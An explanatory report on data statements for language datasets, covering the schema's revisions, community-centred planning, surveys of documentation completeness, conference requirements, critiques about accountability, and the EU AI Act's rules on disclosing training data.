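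These cases are invented, and C3DAR had little outside testing. McMillan-Major spoke to five researchers, whose work covered Cherokee, Turkish, Argentinian Spanish and several signed languages. They generally thought C3DAR looked useful, but none had used it yet. One worried that it could become another form to fill in before research could start. McMillan-Major acknowledges the irony of developing a toolkit for collaboration without a fuller collaboration, which she did not have time to arrange.

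### What Version 3 kept

McMillan-Major and Bender refined this work into Version 3 in 2024. Bender announced the new guide as a resource for writing data statements and planning data collection, and its questions suit both. It includes the two extra elements from C3DAR, Distribution and Maintenance. It also gives much more advice on choosing a licence, one of the things the five researchers had asked for help with.

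The revised schema replaced "speaker" with "language user" because linguists often use "speaker" for anyone who uses a language, including people who sign. McMillan-Major argued that this makes signed languages less visible. The new wording also removes some ambiguity, so a writer documenting sign language videos no longer has to wonder whether "Speaker Demographic" means the signers or an interpreter's voice.

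Version 3 also recommends a process for people to request that data be removed and for the team to judge those requests. McMillan-Major had pointed out that this is hard to do well. The team has to check that someone has the authority to make the request, perhaps on behalf of a relative, and it may have little control over copies others have already downloaded. It therefore makes sense to plan for removal before releasing the data.

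McMillan-Major and Bender now advise writers to use local definitions of demographic categories, "as determined by the community". This should make individual statements more accurate and respectful, but it also makes it harder to combine many statements to find neglected populations, as was originally hoped. If two communities define social class differently, their figures can't simply be added up. Counts of languages avoid this problem because they rely on the standard tags.

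Version 3 does not include everything from C3DAR. Its list of questions under Curation Rationale omits C3DAR's question about how a dataset will support the community's goals. The guide directs readers to C3DAR for projects that communities lead or help design. Leaving the question out keeps the general schema shorter, but teams that never thought of involving the community are the most likely to miss it.

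### When to standardise

By the 2020 workshop, several groups had proposed their own formats for documenting datasets and models. McMillan-Major and colleagues saw that this variety made widespread adoption harder. They asked whether the field should settle on a few formats or leave more time for new ideas, but did not pick a format or a date. They also asked whether a standard should fix the headings or only the information required, and who should set it. Standards bodies can give broad guidance, but McMillan-Major and colleagues expected that each research community would have to work out the details.

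The schema's history is a good argument for waiting to set a standard. A standard based on Version 1 in 2018 would have had no separate elements for limitations or ethical review, and one based on Version 2 in 2021 would have left out distribution and maintenance. But while the field waits, readers have to learn several formats, and dataset creators may choose none of them.

A conference can compromise by requiring documentation without choosing a single format. In 2021 and 2022, the NeurIPS datasets track recommended datasheets, data statements or data nutrition labels, a shorter format modelled on food labels. The conference's 2026 requirement for a machine-readable Croissant file is stricter, but authors can still choose how to describe the data in prose. Requiring such a file is probably a better place to start than requiring set prose headings, because software needs consistent fields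 and human readers can cope with some variety. But a requirement can change how people use a tool. McMillan-Major imagined a university ethics board that made C3DAR compulsory and automated much of it. In this scenario, a researcher and a community completed the form quickly, missed the conversations it was meant to start, and later gave up on the project.

### Whether it suits other data

To see whether the schema could work for data other than language, McMillan-Major and colleagues tried a thought experiment. Each of the three authors took a different type of data: images for detecting motion, sensor readings for training self-driving vehicles, and electrical signals for connecting brains to machines. They went through the 15 elements of Version 2 and agreed that 11 would carry over to all three types, some with minor changes. The other four were Language Varieties, Speaker Demographic,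 Annotator Demographic, and Speech Situation and Text Characteristics.

Most of the 11 are things that any dataset needs, such as a header, a summary and a list of limitations, so 11 out of 15 is less impressive than it sounds. Datasheets already cover much of this for data of any kind. The other four contain most of what a reader needs to compare the people and situations in the data with those where a system will be used, a comparison central to the case for data statements. Annotator Demographic is a surprising inclusion among the four, because people also label images and driving data, and their backgrounds could affect what they notice.

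For other kinds of data, McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman suggest replacing the four elements with ones designed for that data, through a process like the one they used for language. For self-driving vehicles, that would mean working out which facts about roads, weather and pedestrians matter, then asking people who collect such data to try the headings on their own datasets. They did not write statements for real datasets of these kinds or ask specialists to try.

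## Whether documentation reduces bias or makes anyone accountable

The case for data statements depends on people writing, reading and acting on them. McMillan-Major and colleagues list as open research questions whether data statements mitigate bias and how well non-technical readers can follow them. Most of the existing evidence is about other kinds of documentation, so it applies to data statements only by analogy.

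### Whether anyone writes it

Some teams document their datasets thoroughly. The Public DGS Corpus contains 50 hours of video in German Sign Language (DGS), which researchers in Hamburg drew from 560 hours of recordings. Schulder, Blanck and colleagues first described it in *Data Statement for the Public DGS Corpus* (2020), using the Version 1 schema. They updated the statement for Version 2 in 2021 and for Version 3 in 2024, and it is now about twenty pages long.

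The team took a mobile studio to 13 regions, because signers may change the signs they use when they travel to another region, and did not allow hearing people in the room during recording. The most useful warning for developers is probably that annotators translated the English text from the German translations, not from the signing, and that most of them spoke English as a second language. A system trained on this material to translate German Sign Language into English would therefore learn from indirect translations.

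Even this statement has gaps. The team never asked its annotators and translators for consent to publish personal information, so it describes them mainly by the requirements of the job. Annotation began in 2011, seven years before Bender and Friedman proposed data statements, so the team could hardly have planned for one. Documentation also goes out of date. The 2024 version lists a Skype account for people who want to report errors in sign language, but Microsoft closed Skype in 2025.

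A dataset can include a data statement that nobody has filled in. A copy of the repository for za-lid, a South African dataset from the University of Pretoria research group Data Science for Social Impact, contains *Data statement for [Dataset Name]*, an August 2023 file with all the Version 2 headings and none of the answers. Software that checked only whether a data statement exists would count this file.

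Nobody seems to have counted how typical either case is, but three studies of documentation in general show which facts people tend to write down. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 NLP papers. In a trial on 41 other papers, the model's answers matched the final human answers about as closely as two human readers' answers matched each other.

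In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) read the download pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four hosting sites, to check for information based largely on the datasheet questions. They first published the work in 2023, so their counts are the oldest of the three. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used software to compile a "bill of materials", a machine-readable inventory of what went into a model, for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads.

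| Study | What it covers | Often present | Often missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunilovskaya and colleagues | Annotation tasks in NLP papers, 2018–2025 | Recruitment (90.4%), annotators' expertise (86.5%) | Guidelines (34.1%), language proficiency (24.0%), training (18.7%) |
| Rondina and colleagues | Download pages of popular datasets | Past uses (95%), number of examples (90%) | Dates of collection (19%), unsuitable uses (2%), ethics review (1%) |
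| Erfan and colleagues | Models on Hugging Face | Licence (73%) | Any dataset information (39%) |

People mostly record what they needed to know for their own work, such as how many items there were and where the annotators came from. They leave out much of what a stranger would need to judge whether the data suits another purpose. The Nigerian news site in the earlier example would want to know whether the annotators understood Nigerian English, but only about a quarter of the annotation tasks had any information on language proficiency.

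The percentages are rough. Kunilovskaya and colleagues chose papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned annotation, which probably makes the field look better than it is. Rondina and colleagues ignored the papers accompanying the datasets, which probably makes it look worse. The 39% is a generous measure of documentation, because a model's publisher can name a dataset without describing it.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers on hate speech, humour or political stance, where annotators' views matter most, reported language proficiency slightly more often than other papers but did not document annotators systematically better overall. Reporting was also weaker when people judged a model's output than when they labelled a new dataset, even though those judgements are often the main evidence that a system works.

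The hosting site makes a large difference to how complete the documentation is. Rondina and colleagues found licence terms for all the datasets they examined on OpenML and the UCI repository, but for only 48% of those on Hugging Face. They attribute much of this kind of variation to whether a site's own form includes a field for the item. If they are right, adding a few fields to an upload page might improve documentation more than publishing another guide would, though people can also fill in fields without much thought.

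### What conferences ask for

Conferences have some leverage too, since researchers want to publish. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the Association for Computational Linguistics, has authors complete a checklist with every submission. One question is whether they have documented the languages, subject areas and demographic groups in their data. Data statements are listed first among four suggested formats for this documentation. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, and a "no" is not grounds for rejection. However, ACL Rolling Review rejects submissions without review if authors systematically give neither a reason nor the place in the paper where the answer appears.

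This arrangement avoids most of the danger in Bender and Friedman's third scenario, where a strict standard shuts out researchers from under-represented regions, but it also makes it easy to do very little. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), accepted papers now include their completed checklists as appendices, so outsiders can at least see the reasons authors gave.

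The association introduced the checklist in 2022, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues looked for an effect. For each annotation task they calculated a score:

score = number of relevant details reported / number of relevant details

Each task's score is the share of applicable details that the paper gives, so 8 out of 16 scores 0.5. Details that don't apply, such as agreement between annotators when there was only one, don't count against the task. The average score rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, stepped up slightly in 2022 and then rose more slowly than before. The researchers found no evidence that the checklist brought a substantial immediate improvement.

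One possible explanation is that the mix of papers changed, since poorly documented evaluations of models became much more common after 2022. But scores for dataset creation levelled off at about the same time, so this cannot fully explain the result. The researchers suggest that the checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading, partly because NeurIPS had introduced a similar one in 2021. Eight yearly averages with no comparison group cannot show what would have happened without the checklist, but they offer little evidence that a question authors can answer with "no" changes much by itself.

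The 2026 requirement at NeurIPS is firmer. In *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced that the Croissant file accompanying a dataset must now cover its limitations, likely biases and intended uses, among other things. Under NeurIPS's hosting rules, omitting these fields may be grounds for rejection. Authors must consider which groups the data may over- or under-represent and describe the people who collected and annotated it. An automatic validator checks whether the file is complete and correctly formatted, but an author who writes "no known biases" without having looked for any could presumably pass it.

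### Whether readers notice and act

Karen Boyd's *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021) comes closest to directly testing the effect of reading documentation. McMillan-Major and colleagues cite it as a sign that documentation can raise developers' awareness. Boyd gave 23 engineers a machine learning problem and a dataset with deliberate ethical flaws, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Eleven also received a datasheet. They opened it and referred to it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the twelve without one.

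This is encouraging, because busy engineers might well have ignored the datasheet. But the groups were small, the participants knew that a researcher was listening, and the dataset had flaws to find. An engineer at work has to look for the documentation first, and may have a deadline and no other dataset to use. The study is good evidence that a datasheet can prompt engineers to raise concerns, but much weaker evidence that they will go on to build a fairer system. It did not involve data statements, although the two formats overlap enough that a similar result would not be surprising.

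In a later experiment, reported in *What's Documented in AI?* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The new cards were moderately associated with higher weekly downloads, so documentation probably influences which models people choose. But downloads are a poor measure of reduced bias, because a good data statement should discourage some people from using what it describes. For example, an accurate data statement for the language identifier in the Abuja scenario should have led a user to decide against it.

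People often cite a third study, *Everyone Wants to Do the Model Work, Not the Data Work* (2021), as evidence that working without documentation causes harm. Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues examined machine learning projects in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. According to McMillan-Major, insufficient documentation contributed to harmful consequences in 20% of 53 cases, or about 11. For instance, teams lost time on incorrect data or had to abandon data they could no longer use.

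The finding makes it plausible that better documentation would help, but it does not show that documentation would solve the problems. The study did not take similar projects, document half of them and compare the results. A team too rushed to write anything down may also be careless in other ways that could have caused the same problems. Many of the consequences were wasted work, which matters but is different from a system treating some people unfairly. In roughly four cases out of five, poor documentation was not among the causes.

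### What people can do once harm has happened

Suppose the news site buys the filter anyway, and it keeps deleting a Lagos reader's harmless comments. The data statement says that American annotators labelled the Nigerian posts, which is a good explanation for the deletions. To use it, the reader would have to find out which filter the site uses, trace it to the dataset, understand the statement and then find somebody with a duty to respond. The statement can help with the third step if it is written plainly.

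Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald argue in *CounterFAccTual* (2022) that no structure exists to make anyone produce documentation or remedy harm once it is public. They would prefer researchers to work instead on adapting systems in use to address common fairness and accountability problems proactively, with the people whose rights are at stake taking part at every stage. They also want researchers to work on connecting systems to independent outside institutions that can govern them, as a condition of deployment.

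Milagros Miceli and colleagues (2022) think that documentation should do more than diagnose the source of bias, and should aim at "interrogating work practices and decision-making hierarchies" within and between organisations. A list of annotators' ages and first languages can lead readers to attribute any bias in the labels to the annotators, who may have been following a client's instructions that they had no power to question.

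Data statements partly meet this second objection. The schema has room for pay, funding and the people who wrote the guidelines. Schulder and colleagues disclose that annotators of the German Sign Language corpus earned the university's standard student wage, and that translation contracts went to the lowest qualified bidder. But the Version 2 prompts do not cover whether annotators could dispute an instruction or who overruled them, and an employer is unlikely to volunteer that information under "Other" if it is damaging.

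McMillan-Major replied to both criticisms in 2023. She conceded that documentation has no means of enforcement, but said academics like it anyway because it is a concrete product that fits into a conference paper and can earn citations. She thought companies and governments have no such incentive, even under newer laws such as the EU's data protection regulation. She also warned that researchers might discuss best practices with a community to win its consent, then abandon those practices once the project is under way.

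McMillan-Major accepted Miceli and colleagues' point and said that people planning datasets with C3DAR should question how data gets made and where its categories come from. She noted that C3DAR is meant for equal partners, whereas crowdsourced annotation has a hierarchy of employers and workers.

She disagreed with Gansky and McDonald mainly over who should do the enforcing. She was reluctant to make governments the judges of fairness, because they have been as complicit as companies and universities in violating the rights of minoritised communities. She suggested strengthening tribal governance instead. Deaf communities would need a different approach, because the law ties their rights to signed languages to disability rights. In general she favoured accountability based on restorative justice, in which researchers have to understand the harm earlier research did, and communities are guaranteed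 the return of their knowledge and results.

She has good reason to distrust the state on behalf of these communities. But her answer works best when a community and a research team negotiate before any data is collected, because the community can still refuse. The people who posted the 19,000 tweets in the hate speech dataset never had that chance, and neither did the Lagos reader, who may not be in the data at all. A court or public regulator, however unreliable, may be the only body with the power to demand an explanation from a company that has already collected its data and sold its product.

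### Making disclosure compulsory

McMillan-Major has supported regulation. She co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Bender, Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who used a pseudonym. The paper advised developers to budget for documentation and warned of "documentation debt", which builds up when datasets are undocumented and too large to document afterwards. It argued that documentation makes accountability possible and that undocumented training data leaves people who are harmed without recourse.

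In March 2023 the same four responded to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They wanted regulation that would make companies document and disclose their training data and model architectures, and hold the builders accountable for what their systems produce. Accountability matters as much as disclosure because it would create the duty to answer that Gansky and McDonald found missing, and people could then use the disclosures as evidence.

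The European Union's AI Act has since made a limited form of disclosure compulsory. Companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU must publish a summary of the content they used for training. The requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and models already on the market have until August 2027. The European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026, including through fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

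Companies follow a template that the Commission published in July 2025. They describe the kinds of content they used, give its size in broad ranges, and list the main public datasets. They also say whether they used licensed material, data from their own users or synthetic data. For text and images collected from the web, larger companies name the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. Companies also explain how they respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content.

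A summary like this mainly helps people find out whether a company took their material. A newspaper, for example, can look for its own domain in the list and consider its legal options. The summary is much less useful for judging whether a system suits particular users because, unlike a data statement, it doesn't describe in detail who wrote or labelled the language. It covers the training data of a whole model rather than one dataset, so it and a data statement would complement each other.

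Developers have generally not volunteered detailed information about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, scores major AI companies out of 100 for what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects on which the companies were most secretive. The fall partly reflects a harder test, because the researchers added companies and changed the questions.

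Some of these omissions are unavoidable, because no company can give the ages and first languages of everyone whose writing it took from the web. Even a conscientious data statement for such a collection would have "unknown" under many headings. But companies also hire people to write example answers and rate what their models produce. They choose and instruct these people and set their pay, so they could fill in most of the Annotator Demographic section if they had to.
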